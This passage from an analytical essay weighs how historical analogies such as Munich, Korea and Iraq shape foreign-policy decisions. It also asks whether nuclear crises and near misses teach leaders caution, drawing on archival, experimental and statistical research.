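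None of this shows that the analogies came before the decision. An official who has already made up his mind may write himself a note about Munich for reassurance. Historians can seldom tell from archives which thought came first, which is one reason psychologists have turned to experiments.

A further difficulty is that officials could draw opposite lessons from Korea. In July 1965 Bundy listed the arguments that critics would make, including that the United States was fighting the war in Asia that MacArthur and others had warned against for twenty years. Ball used Korea to argue that the public would not put up with a long war. In 1954, only a year after the Korean armistice, President Eisenhower declined to send American forces to rescue the French at Dien Bien Phu. He had Munich in mind too, since he wrote to Churchill that April about the failure to stop Hirohito, Mussolini and Hitler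 in time. Memories of Korea and the 1930s were at least as fresh then as in 1965, so something besides the analogies must have changed between the two decisions.

### Other explanations

By 1965 three presidents had promised to support South Vietnam, and many officials cared more about the promise than about the country. In March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, assigned weights to American aims in *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam*. He gave 70 percent to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor, 20 percent to keeping South Vietnam and its neighbors out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to a better and freer life for the South Vietnamese. Someone with those priorities could favor sending troops without thinking about Korea or Munich, even with little hope of winning.

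Containment, the American policy of stopping communism from spreading, was also a reason to intervene. The March 1964 statement *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam* predicted that if the South fell, almost all of Southeast Asia would probably follow or come to terms with communism, and that the threat to India, Australia and Japan would grow. But 1954 is again a difficulty for this explanation, because Eisenhower believed much the same then and did not intervene.

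Neither explanation is fully separate from the analogies. Khong observes that for Americans Munich is also a code word for credibility, because Britain's allies stopped trusting its guarantees afterward. Officials who believed one defeat would lead to many got that belief partly from the 1930s. But by 1965 the belief had been official policy for more than fifteen years, and a younger official could have picked it up at work without thinking much about Munich.

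Domestic politics is the most serious rival to analogies as an explanation. Record (1998), in *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy*, judges that fear of a political backlash for abandoning South Vietnam drove the decision as much as any other factor, and that the lesson of Munich was perhaps the strongest of the rest. In a taped conversation reported by the Los Angeles Times (*LBJ's Viet Words Return to Haunt Him*), Johnson asked Senator Richard Russell whether Congress would not impeach a president who ran out on Vietnam. Francis Bator, who worked on Johnson's national security staff, argues in *No Good Choices* (American Academy of Arts and Sciences) that Johnson believed a retreat in 1965 would have killed his Great Society social reforms in Congress.

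Vice President Hubert Humphrey read the politics differently. In a February 1965 memorandum, reproduced by Not Even Past, he warned Johnson that the public had little enthusiasm for a major war and that escalation could hurt the Democrats. An aide later said he had given it to the president, though there is no firm evidence that Johnson read it. Johnson had just won a landslide and was perhaps politically strong enough to take the advice. His memoir suggests that he didn't because he remembered the bitter argument over who had "lost" China to communism in 1949 and expected one over Vietnam to be worse. That is also a historical analogy, about American politics, but it isn't among Khong's three.

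Johnson's wish to protect the Great Society also explains why he did not order a mobilization, which the Korea analogy explained poorly. Herring (2015), in *The War Bells Have Rung*, a study of Johnson's taped conversations, notes that he made the troop decision during the same seven weeks in which landmark reform laws were passing, and quotes him lamenting that he did not want to be known as "a War President." Requesting huge sums and a reserve call-up would have given opponents in Congress a reason to set aside the reforms. Johnson ended the July 21 meeting by asking his advisers to keep reminding people that the administration was doing other things besides bombing. His memoir gives only the diplomatic reason for avoiding a call-up, but as a former president he had a strong motive to prefer that explanation.

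Khong's argument is therefore strongest on the limits of the war, above all the refusal to invade the North, because officials remembered China's intervention in Korea and had a specific reason to avoid provoking another. It is weaker on why they intervened at all. Credibility, containment, domestic politics and Munich were all reasons to stay in, and the decision might have been the same if any one of them had been absent. Despite the limits, the American force eventually grew to more than 540,000 troops, according to ADST, which publishes the oral histories of American diplomats.

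### Khong's later advice

Thirty years after the book, Khong moved from explaining how leaders use analogies to advising them on what to avoid. His article "How not to learn from history" was in a September 2022 special issue of the journal *International Affairs* on foreign policy failures. In *International relations*, a summary of the issue, Kramer and Muttreja (2022) explain that Khong asks which mistakes people make when they learn from history and whether policymakers know about them, and applies the answers to the habit of seeing the rivalry between the United States and China as a new Cold War.

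In his 2021 essay, for example, he praised Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, two officials in the incoming Biden administration, for rejecting the Cold War as an overall model for dealing with China while borrowing particular devices from it, such as military hotlines and arms control agreements. He worried that somebody would invoke Munich in a crisis over Taiwan. He thought leaders should assess such a crisis from the facts, clearly stated strategic principles and international law, and should be able to reach any decision to fight without mentioning Munich.

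That standard is demanding, and Khong himself says people rarely reason that way. He asks whether policymakers know the pitfalls of analogies, but knowing them may not be enough. Bundy knew in 1965 that an analogy could mislead, and he chose to test the French comparison carefully, point by point. That comparison suggested leaving Vietnam, and there is no sign that he tested the Korean analogy in the same way.

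## Do analogies change judgments or only justify them?

Sceptics think leaders choose based on ideology, party or interest, and only afterward look for a past event that makes the choice sound wise. Khong's archival evidence on Vietnam could not rule this out. Testing it requires comparing people who are alike except for the analogy. Political scientists have tried this with legislators, whose politics are on record, and psychologists have done it in experiments.

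### Munich and Vietnam in Congress

In January 1991 Congress debated whether to let President George H. W. Bush use force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Supporters warned of another Munich and opponents of another Vietnam. In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, Taylor and Rourke (1995) tested whether these analogies affected members' decisions or whether ideology and party alone could explain those decisions. They concluded that members mostly used analogies "merely as post-hoc justifications" for choices that ideology and partisanship had determined. According to Kaarbo and Kenealy (2016), in *Precedents, Parliaments, and Foreign Policy*, the use of analogies divided clearly along party lines, which Taylor and Rourke took as a sign that members were using them strategically.

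In the House vote, Republicans supported the use of force by 164 to 3, and Democrats opposed it by 179 to 86. Someone who knew only each member's party would have guessed about four votes in five correctly, so there was little left for an analogy to explain.

However, earlier wars can shape a politician's party and ideology. A congressman who came of age during the Vietnam War might have turned against it, become a dovish Democrat as a result, and then cited Vietnam when he voted against war with Iraq in 1991. In a statistical analysis, his party and ideology would account for his vote and his mention of Vietnam would add nothing, even though Vietnam had led him to both. Taylor and Rourke's result is good evidence that few members changed sides that winter because somebody compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, but much weaker evidence on whether earlier wars had shaped members' politics.

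Members of Congress were also voting yes or no on a proposal from the president, who had to decide earlier. *Statecraft, Decision-Making, and the Varieties of Historical Experience* (Inboden, 2013) draws on a letter that Bush wrote to his children on December 31, 1990. Bush, a Navy pilot in the Second World War, asked how many lives the democracies might have saved by using force sooner instead of appeasement. He didn't need his children's political support, so he probably believed the comparison. But he had already announced a large increase in the American force in November, and the United Nations had given Iraq a deadline of January 15. He could have believed the comparison and still have gone to war for other reasons, such as the security of the world's oil.

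*The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War*, a 2006 conference paper, gives another reason for doubt: presidents avoided invoking Munich when the risk of war with the Soviet Union or China was greater. If the lesson of Munich drove decisions, presidents should have invoked it most against the strongest opponents. There is at least one large exception. In his televised speech on Cuba in October 1962, Kennedy told Americans that the 1930s had taught them not to leave aggression unchallenged. Even where the pattern holds, a president may have believed that concessions were dangerous but that a nuclear war would be worse.

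### Iraq in London, Germany in Baghdad

Legislators' use of historical analogies does not always follow party lines. In August 2013, after a chemical attack on a suburb of Damascus, the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support military action against the Syrian government. He lost by 285 votes to 272. Kaarbo and Kenealy found that opponents of action in every party cited the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a warning, so party cannot explain the use of this analogy, whereas it could in Congress.

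Most members who mentioned Iraq discussed how Tony Blair's government had decided to go to war, using intelligence that turned out to be wrong. They wanted to give the UN inspectors in Syria more time and to see more of the intelligence. Cameron spent much of his opening speech explaining how Syria differed from Iraq, and assured the House that the intelligence services had since reformed their procedures. Kaarbo and Kenealy propose adding lessons about process to Khong's list of tasks, because a past event can teach people how to make a decision as well as what to decide.

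This use of Iraq is harder to dismiss as a justification for a fixed position. Labour's opposition motion also failed, and like the government's, it left military action open once there was more evidence. Most members therefore voted for a motion that kept force available, and the lesson of Iraq seems to have raised the standard of proof they asked for. But asking for more proof is also a convenient way to oppose a prime minister without appearing to excuse a chemical attack, and Kaarbo and Kenealy accept that members who already opposed intervention probably used Iraq strategically. The vote was also so close that seven members changing sides would have reversed it, and Cameron's party managers had prepared for it badly.

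The American occupation of Iraq is a clearer case of an analogy guiding what officials did. George W. Bush's administration often publicly compared its plans for Iraq with the rebuilding of Germany after 1945, and some scholars think the comparison served to justify an invasion it had already chosen. David and Prémont, in *Bad Analogical Reasoning and Post-War Operations in Iraq After 2003*, argue that the comparison also guided the planning. Officials modeled the removal of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public life on the Allies' purge of Nazis. Noah Feldman, an adviser to the occupation authorities, recalled that on a flight to Baghdad in the spring of 2003, where nobody needed persuading, all his colleagues who were awake were reading about the occupations of Germany and Japan.

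A sceptic can still ask why these officials chose Germany. David and Prémont point out that Vietnam, the 1991 Gulf War and the Balkan wars were all more recent and closer to the officials' own experience, so under Jervis's conditions they should have been more likely to choose one of those. But Germany and Japan were the only cases of nation-building that the officials regarded as successes. They wanted a hopeful precedent and then copied its details, so the analogy may have begun as a justification and later become a plan.

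### Irrelevant reminders

Experiments randomly assign people to analogies, so people's politics should not explain a difference between the groups. In *Seeing the past in the present*, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich (1981) gave 42 political science undergraduates an invented crisis in which an aggressive neighbor threatened a small democracy. In a version with small reminders of the Second World War, refugees fled in boxcars, the expected invasion was called a "Blitzkrieg," and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In a version with reminders of Vietnam, the refugees fled in small boats, the invasion was a "Quickstrike," and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall. The students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention, even though details like the name of a hall have no bearing on whether to defend a country.

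These students had no earlier decision to justify, so the result counts directly against the view that analogies only justify decisions already made. But the study was small. If the groups were equal, at most about twenty students read each version, so even a real effect could be much larger or smaller than it appears.

Gilovich also tested people on a subject they knew well. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary college players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position, even though judging players is part of a coach's job.

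### Retrieval and mapping

The reminders worked because of how people find analogies. Psychologists distinguish retrieval, in which a past event comes to mind, from mapping, in which a person works out how its parts correspond to those of the present one. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush*, review evidence that the two depend on different kinds of similarity. Retrieval depends heavily on surface features, such as a boxcar or a dictator's uniform, which are easy to notice but may have nothing to do with the outcome. Mapping depends more on structure, meaning how the parts relate, especially what caused what. The separation is not complete, but people are much better at comparing causes once they have an analogy than at finding one whose causes match.

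Spellman and Holyoak studied mapping by surveying psychology students in Los Angeles on January 17 and 18, 1991, just after the bombing of Iraq began. They asked the students to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler, whether or not they agreed, and to name the best match from the Second World War for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President Bush.

The comparison does not settle who Bush is. He resembles Franklin Roosevelt because both were American presidents, and because the United States supplied most of the Allies' equipment in both wars. But he also resembles Winston Churchill, who led the resistance to Hitler while the United States was still out of the war. Of the 122 students who attempted the task, 42 gave answers complete enough to analyze:

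| Match for the United States of 1991 | Bush as Roosevelt | Bush as Churchill |
|---|---|---|
| The United States in the Second World War | 21 | 6 |
| Britain | 2 | 13 |

Of the 42 students, 34 kept the leader and the country together. The choice affected other matches as well. Among the students who matched the United States with its earlier self and found a match for Saudi Arabia, half matched Saudi Arabia with Britain. None of those who had matched the United States with Britain did so, and most of them chose France.

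People therefore fit the parts of an analogy together so that they make sense as a whole, but only after something has suggested the analogy to them. Newspapers had suggested it in 1991, and the researchers did so in the survey. A leader who recalls an event because of its surface features can map it carefully onto the current situation and still be reasoning from the wrong event.

Spellman and Holyoak's evidence doesn't fully support their remark that it would hardly be an exaggeration to say "the United States went to war over an analogy." The students were following instructions, and matching Bush with Churchill need not make anyone more willing to fight. About a third of those who attempted the task could not complete the matches for Bush and the United States, so for many people "Saddam is Hitler" may have been little more than a slogan.

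### Expecting history to repeat itself

If analogies affect decisions, they should change what people expect to happen. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) tested this on real events whose outcome nobody yet knew. In two of their four experiments, people read either that the harsh Versailles Treaty of 1919 had helped cause the Second World War, or that the soft Munich agreement had. They then read a made-up newspaper article that described American policy toward Iran's nuclear program as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and estimated how likely Iran was to use the program for weapons. People who had learned the lesson of Munich should think this more likely under a conciliatory policy, and those who had learned the lesson of Versailles should think it more likely under an uncompromising one.

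The first experiment, with 132 students, and the second, with 392 British adults, found no such effect overall. A third, about Italy's part in the fight against the Islamic State, found an effect on whether people expected the intervention to succeed, but not on whether they expected a terrorist attack in Italy. The average effect across all four experiments was 0.08 standard deviations. An effect that small means that a randomly chosen person whose lesson pointed to a bad outcome would be more pessimistic than a randomly chosen person whose lesson did not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the lessons had no effect.

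The effect was larger among people who knew distinctly less than average about the current situation, at 0.24 standard deviations, which raises the 52 to about 57. Better-informed people mostly ignored the lesson, and in the second experiment their predictions, if anything, went in the opposite direction. Ghilani and colleagues noticed this difference by chance in the first experiment and predicted it in advance for the others, which makes it more credible, though it was not statistically significant in the third.

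These results are much weaker than Gilovich's and come from far more people. Invented crises may exaggerate the influence of analogies because readers know nothing about the place except what the experimenter has written, whereas people already had opinions about Iran.

### Analogies as persuasion

Sceptics and their critics agree that leaders use analogies to win support. When Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked foreign countries for help against the Russian invasion in 2022, he appealed to each audience's own past. Menon, Abramson and colleagues (2025) studied these appeals in *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes*. Zelensky invoked the Second World War in Britain and Pearl Harbor in the United States. The invasion was the same in both speeches, so the audience must have influenced his choice of analogy.

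Appeals to historical analogies are popular, but it has been less clear whether they work. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz 2024) reviews earlier studies and judges that most point to weak effects or none. In Chile, for instance, comparing police violence with repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet raised support for police reform only among people already inclined toward it, such as those on the left.

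Their own three experiments, with 4,444 American adults in 2023 and 2024, gave more positive results. Each person read about a crisis set in 2030 and the president's response. In one crisis, China invades Taiwan and the president responds with force. In another, China builds a military base in Panama and the president orders a naval blockade. The decision was the same for everyone, but some people also read the president's comparison with Munich or the Cuban Missile Crisis. On average, reading an analogy raised by 7.4 percentage points the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy.

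Analogies raised favorable judgments of the president's qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points, compared with 7.8 points for the belief that the policy would succeed. Analogies may therefore help presidents partly by making them sound well informed.

An analogy also had to support the policy the president chose. In a crisis over Iran's nuclear program, the president ordered a limited strike and cited Vietnam or the Philippine–American War, a costly American conquest that began in 1899, as a reason not to overthrow the Iranian government. Neither comparison had a statistically significant effect, probably because a reason not to overthrow the government is not a reason to order a strike. Past failures did not persuade people more than past successes did, although Blair and colleagues had expected them to, based on Johnson and Tierney's work on negativity bias.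 They described the American intervention in Bosnia to some people as a success that saved lives and to others as a failure because it came too late, and found no evidence that the second description was more persuasive.

In these comparisons, people who did not read an analogy read no justification at all, so any decent reason might have helped the president as much. To test this, the last experiment gave some people the Taiwan scenario with different sources for the same argument, that China was expansionist and that success would embolden it. The president attributed the argument to Munich, a gut feeling or government experts. Munich won more approval than the gut feeling, but there was no detectable difference between Munich and the experts. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action*, the version published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in August 2026,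 adds that appeals to experts affect opinion in similar ways to analogies. History seems to be one of several respectable kinds of reason that persuade the public.

A politician who has already decided on a policy still gains something by adding an analogy, which fits the sceptics' view that analogies only justify decisions. But "only" is misleading, because a justification that works changes the judgment of the people who hear it. They may include members of the cabinet or Congress whose support the leader needs, and a leader who can't win them over may have to choose a different policy. An analogy can therefore affect what a government does even if it never affected the judgment of the leader who used it.

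### From students and voters to leaders

None of these experiments tested historical analogies on senior officials. Blair and colleagues hope someone will repeat theirs with senior officials, and they expect similar results because the political scientist Joshua Kertzer has found that experiments on the public tend to come out the same way with elites. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) provides other evidence that officials have ordinary human failings. It found widespread overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials.

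Officials may still be harder to sway. Scholten and Zhirkov (2025), in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, ran identical experiments on State Department employees and ordinary Americans to test whether people are less willing to fight other democracies. The officials were more opposed to attacking democracies than the public was, and their preferences about war and peace were generally stronger. A comparison is less likely to change the minds of people with strong preferences.

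The experiments can show that analogies can change a judgment, because participants were randomly assigned to see them or not. If knowledge of the present situation weakens an analogy's effect, as Ghilani and colleagues found, analogies should matter most in the first days of a crisis and in countries a leader knows little about. Truman on his flight back to Washington in 1950 fits that description better than Johnson in July 1965, who had been receiving reports on Vietnam for years.

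The size of the effect in a laboratory is a poor guide to its size in a government. A participant who spends a few minutes reading a paragraph about Munich will forget most of it and has nothing to lose by answering carelessly. A leader may have thought about the same event for decades and built a career on its lesson, which could make its influence far greater. Or advisers may argue against the comparison for weeks until it has little influence, which can hardly happen in an online survey. Experimenters can randomly assign people to read about the 1930s but not to have lived through them, so they have not tested the kind of experience that Jervis thought mattered most.

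## Does living through a crisis teach more than reading about one?

Michael Cohen (2015) argues in *Fear and Learning in Tehran* that leaders of new nuclear powers learn how dangerous nuclear threats are only when they personally expect a nuclear war, and that no amount of reading has the same effect. He considers China's experience typical. Chinese leaders followed the Cuban Missile Crisis closely and publicly accused Khrushchev of recklessness for sending the missiles and cowardice for withdrawing them, yet seven years later they were preparing their capital for a Soviet nuclear strike. Jervis also expected first-hand experience to count for more than second-hand, but Cohen makes a stronger claim and gives a psychological reason for it.

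### Fear at the brink

Cohen's (2018) theory in *Fear and loathing* begins with a government that has recently acquired nuclear weapons and dislikes some existing arrangement, such as a border. Its leader tries brinkmanship, seeking concessions by raising the risk of war. Cohen attributes this early boldness to availability, presumably because the bomb's power comes to mind more easily than the difficulty of winning concessions by threatening to use it. Sooner or later the threats cause a crisis in which the leader expects nuclear war within hours or days. The leader then avoids whatever seems likely to bring the fear back, including land grabs, ultimatums and limited uses of force. Cohen's leading example is Khrushchev, who became more cautious after 1962.

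The fear has this effect only if the leader believes he has some control over whether war breaks out. Cohen compares a nuclear crisis to meeting a bear, in that people don't run if they think they can't escape. In 2015 he concluded that if Iran built a bomb, the United States should avoid threatening to overthrow its government, because a leader who thought he would lose power anyway would have no reason to be careful.

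Much of the psychology comes from a 2001 paper by Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, *Fear, Anger, and Risk*. They found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and bolder choices. This was true whether people were fearful or angry by temperament or because the experimenters had induced the emotion. Lerner and Keltner explained the difference by arguing that fearful people tend to see events as uncertain and beyond their control, while angry people tend to see them as certain and within their control.

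This supports Cohen's claim that fear produces caution, but it makes the condition about control harder to state. *Spillover Effects of Loss of Control on Risky Decision-Making* reviews evidence that people who feel in control underestimate risks, and suggests that losing control may make them more cautious. Cohen's leader must therefore feel enough control to think caution worthwhile, but not so much that he feels safe. Cohen infers that his leaders were in this middle range from their supreme authority at home, which gave them no control over the other side's actions. Anger also complicates the claim, because Lerner and Keltner's findings imply that a leader who is furious after a crisis should take more risks.

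Cohen also says that fear affects world leaders far more than it affects students in a laboratory. That is plausible, since a nuclear alert is more frightening than being shown a picture of a snake, but no experiment has shown it.

### Mao in 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. China had tested its first nuclear weapon less than five years earlier. Over the following months, the Chinese government dug tunnels under its cities, and Mao Zedong's doctor remembered the authorities moving millions of people to the countryside. In August Mao said the central leaders should not all gather in Beijing, because "even one atomic bomb will kill many of us." They left the capital soon afterward. When a Soviet delegation flew in for talks that October, Chinese commanders feared the flight was cover for an attack and put their missile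 forces on highest alert.

The attack never came, and the two governments agreed on measures to prevent further clashes. Cohen notes that China has not used force against Soviet or Russian positions since.

The evidence of Mao's fear is unusually strong, because he spoke about the danger privately at the time and acted on it at great expense. Some of Cohen's most vivid details are about Mao's deputy, Lin Biao, who demanded news of the Soviet aircraft every few minutes and put off his afternoon nap, but Mao's own words are enough to show that he was afraid.

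It is harder to show that fear changed Chinese policy. Mao also learned in 1969 that the Soviet Union might answer a border ambush with a nuclear attack, which would have given him good reason to stop ambushing Soviet troops even if he had felt no fear. Cohen himself suggests that the bomb may have emboldened China only to respond more forcefully to aggressive Soviet patrols. If so, Mao had less of a campaign to abandon than Khrushchev did.

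China's new caution was also narrow. In January 1974, with Mao still in charge, Chinese forces took the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam. Cohen can fairly reply that frightened people avoid situations like the one that scared them, and that South Vietnam was nothing like the Soviet Union. But that would mean fear made Mao careful with the Soviet Union without making him wary of seizing territory in general.

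### Musharraf in 2002

Pakistan had nuclear weapons by about 1990. Deaths in Kashmir, where it sponsored an insurgency against Indian rule, rose from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied Indian mountain positions near Kargil and set off a short war. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief who planned the operation, seized power that October. After an attack on India's parliament in December 2001, both countries kept their armies mobilized for ten months.

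The most dangerous moment came in May 2002, when militants killed about 30 people at an army camp in Jammu. The Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, threatened to invade, and Musharraf responded with three missile tests and threats of nuclear attack. Cohen believes Musharraf became truly afraid at the end of that month, and quotes a description that says he had "hardly slept." On June 1 Musharraf warned publicly against miscalculation. Pakistan later turned to secret diplomacy with India, and by 2012 deaths in Kashmir had fallen almost to their pre-1990 level.

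This evidence of fear is weaker than the evidence for Mao. A president facing invasion has reason to sound alarmed in public whatever he feels, because doing so may bring in foreign mediators. Cohen also treats the volume of newspaper stories as a sign that Musharraf was afraid. Pakistani coverage in the last week of May was about eight times as heavy as in December 2001. But it was only two-thirds to four-fifths as heavy as at the height of the Kargil War, when, by Cohen's account, Musharraf was not afraid of nuclear war. If coverage tracked a leader's fear, Musharraf should have been more afraid during Kargil.

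Musharraf gave a different explanation in June 2003, when he told the Washington Post that there would be no war with India because both countries' leaders understood the danger: "We've fought three wars and we know the hazards of war." Cohen treats this as a result of the 2002 crisis, but Musharraf credited the wars, most likely those of 1947, 1965 and 1971. He had served in the last two and still planned Kargil, so his explanation isn't very convincing either.

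American pressure is the main rival explanation. The United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and pressed Musharraf to rein in the militants. Cohen concedes that the pressure and the fear came at the same time and are hard to separate, but argues that Pakistan never really gave in. It handed no militants over to India and released many of those it arrested. He adds that American pressure cannot explain why Pakistan used nuclear threats before May 2002 and diplomacy afterward.

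The first reply also weakens Cohen's own case, since a president who let militants go had not given up every risky policy. The second leaves out how closely the timing of the pressure matches the same dates. In June 2002 the American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, got Musharraf to promise to permanently stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir. Militants also tried twice to kill Musharraf in December 2003, which gave him a reason unrelated to nuclear war to turn against them. Fear may well have contributed, but this case is not enough to establish that it was decisive.

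### Leaders who never reached the brink

Cohen's *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017) studies the Soviet Union and Pakistan in depth, and the United States, China and India more briefly. Studying only leaders who had crises biases the comparison between experience and reading. A leader whom books or other countries' crises had made careful would probably never have come close to nuclear war, and so would not be in the sample. Reading will therefore look useless even if it has prevented many crises.

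A second problem is that crises tend to happen when governments are taking the most risks, so a calmer period would often follow even if nobody had learned anything. Patients who see a doctor when they feel worst often improve for the same reason. The first quiet years after a crisis are therefore poor evidence of learning, though this effect does not explain decades of restraint between Moscow and Beijing.

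Cohen says a leader must feel fear to change course. But he also says that the United States, Britain and France moderated their behavior after early experience with nuclear weapons, and that it is not clear fear played a role, so leaders can apparently become cautious without it.

### Counting disputes

Statistics on all nuclear states avoid some of these problems. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, Horowitz (2009) tested whether how long a state has had nuclear weapons affects its behavior in militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. States that had recently acquired nuclear weapons were significantly more likely to respond with force or threats when challenged, and their opponents were more likely to respond to them the same way. Both effects reversed as states had the weapons for longer.

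Cohen set out to explain this pattern, but it would look much the same if governments learned gradually from routine or improved their control over their weapons. Part of the change also comes from opponents, who may have learned when to take a nuclear state's threats seriously. Cohen also expects bold leaders to start challenges, which differs from responding to them.

A simple comparison on the political science website Good Authority casts doubt on the early boldness of new nuclear states. It compares how many disputes per year states had with and without nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 2001, among those that acquired them. The United States had them from the start, which leaves eight countries. Six of these (China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain) were in fewer disputes a year once they had nuclear weapons, and started fewer. The Soviet Union and South Africa showed the opposite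 pattern, but the Soviet Union had only four non-nuclear years to compare. After adjustment for economic size and worldwide trends, nuclear weapons were associated with about half a dispute fewer per year, a result close to the weakest conventional standard of statistical significance.

A long-run average can hide a short burst of aggression. Suppose a country has two disputes a year before it gets the bomb, three a year for the next five years, and one a year for the twenty after that. Its nuclear-era average is (15 + 20) / 25 = 1.4, which looks like a decline from two even though the country was more aggressive at first. So most of these declines are compatible with Cohen's theory. Pakistan's decline is harder to reconcile with it, because the data stop in 2001, before the crisis that supposedly taught Musharraf caution. Under his theory, every nuclear year in Pakistan's average should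 be a bold one, yet the average still fell. Cohen could answer that Pakistan's disputes became fewer but more dangerous, and that a count of disputes between states misses much of Pakistan's support for insurgents.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, criticize the statistical research. Earlier work implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. Using methods they consider more appropriate, Bell and Miller found no significant difference. There are few nuclear pairs and very few wars, so a single event such as Kargil can greatly change the estimate. They found more low-level conflict, but not more war, when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. They think this is because states acquire wider interests along with the bomb, not because the bomb protects them when they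 attack stronger opponents. If so, disputes might later decline because the new claims have been settled, even if no crisis had frightened anyone.

### Leaders who have seen combat

Far more leaders have been to war than have faced a nuclear crisis. Horowitz and Stam (2014) collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004 for *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*. They found that former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were the most likely to start militarized disputes and wars.

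Combat experience apparently makes leaders less ready to use force than leaders who served but never fought. Soldiers who never fight still study war, train for it and spend years among people who have been in one, so this difference is what one would expect if danger teaches something that training does not.

Former rebels complicate this reading, because many of them saw a lot of fighting. But rebels who become heads of state have usually won, so for them violence was dangerous but also worked. An ordinary soldier may survive a war without gaining anything from it. People may therefore learn different things from danger depending on how it turned out. Mao had fought for decades and won a civil war, and he still went ahead with the ambush at Zhenbao.

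These leaders did not enter combat at random. People who seek out the front, or whom commanders choose for it, may already differ from those who stay behind, and voters and parties may favor some kinds of veterans over others. Horowitz and Stam's large sample makes it unlikely that a few unusual men account for the pattern, but sample size can't correct for these selection effects.

### When a close call reassures people

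A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, largely by chance, did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how managers judge risk, have repeatedly found that near misses make people less cautious, whereas Cohen's theory implies that they frighten people into caution.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) describes a study in which students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Ratings after a near miss were similar to those after a success, and both differed significantly from ratings after a failure. NASA had good reason to worry about this, because insulating foam had struck space shuttles on several flights without causing disaster before it fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

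Dillon and Tinsley showed that people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. The near miss made the danger feel smaller, although it did not necessarily lower people's estimate of the probability of failure. Lowering that estimate after a safe outcome could be reasonable, but people who take more risk without lowering it are acting on a feeling that their own estimate does not support.

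Near misses can make experts less cautious too. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) gave similar problems to members of the public and to specialists in risk and natural disasters. Both groups bought less insurance after a near miss and were less willing to evacuate, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

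Whether a near miss reassures people depends on what they notice about it. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told some people about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm, and others about a near miss with conspicuous bad consequences. Only hearing about the harmless one made people less likely to protect themselves than hearing of no near miss. It also made them more optimistic in general, but didn't change their willingness to take risks. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if people take it as a sign that they or their defenses can cope, and "vulnerable" if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

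Personality also affects how people interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 people, that measures how a person tends to interpret them. Scores on the scale predicted how people responded to an imagined disaster.

Evidence from real near misses is more mixed than evidence from the experiments. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 Floridians as the storm approached in 2019, and 255 of them again months after it had missed the state. Those 255 were less worried the second time, but almost anyone worries less once a hurricane has gone, and the survey cannot show whether they were less worried than before the storm formed. Dillon cites an earlier study of South Carolina, which one hurricane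 missed in 1996 and another threatened soon afterward. That study found no sign that people ignored the second warning because the first hurricane had missed.

Some close calls seem to alarm people. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, found that the 106 who reported a close call on a farm in the past year saw farm work as more dangerous than the other students did. They may also have been doing more dangerous jobs, which would explain both the close calls and the worry. Even so, AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal" in showing that people find near misses reassuring.

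### Luck and resilience

A leader who survives a crisis has two pieces of evidence, that there was no war and how war was avoided. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that nuclear crises are fragile or robust. Out of a hundred crises of each kind, let the results be:

| How the crisis ends | If crises are fragile | If crises are robust |
|---|---|---|
| War | 20 | 1 |
| No war, but only by luck | 40 | 9 |
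| No war, with room to spare | 40 | 90 |

Before the crisis, he should put the chance of war at 21 in 200, or 10.5 percent. If he later knows only that there was no war, he is in one of the other 179 cases, 80 of which are fragile. Survival alone should reassure him only slightly, because the probability that crises are fragile falls from 50 percent to about 45 percent, and the chance of war in the next one falls from 10.5 percent to 9.5 percent.

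If he discovers that luck saved him, he is in one of 49 cases, 40 of them fragile, and the chance of war next time rises to 16.5 percent. If he learns instead that both governments had firm control of their forces and plenty of time, it falls to about 7 percent. Whether the peaceful ending should frighten or reassure him therefore depends on how it came about. People who rate near misses like successes in effect ignore the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

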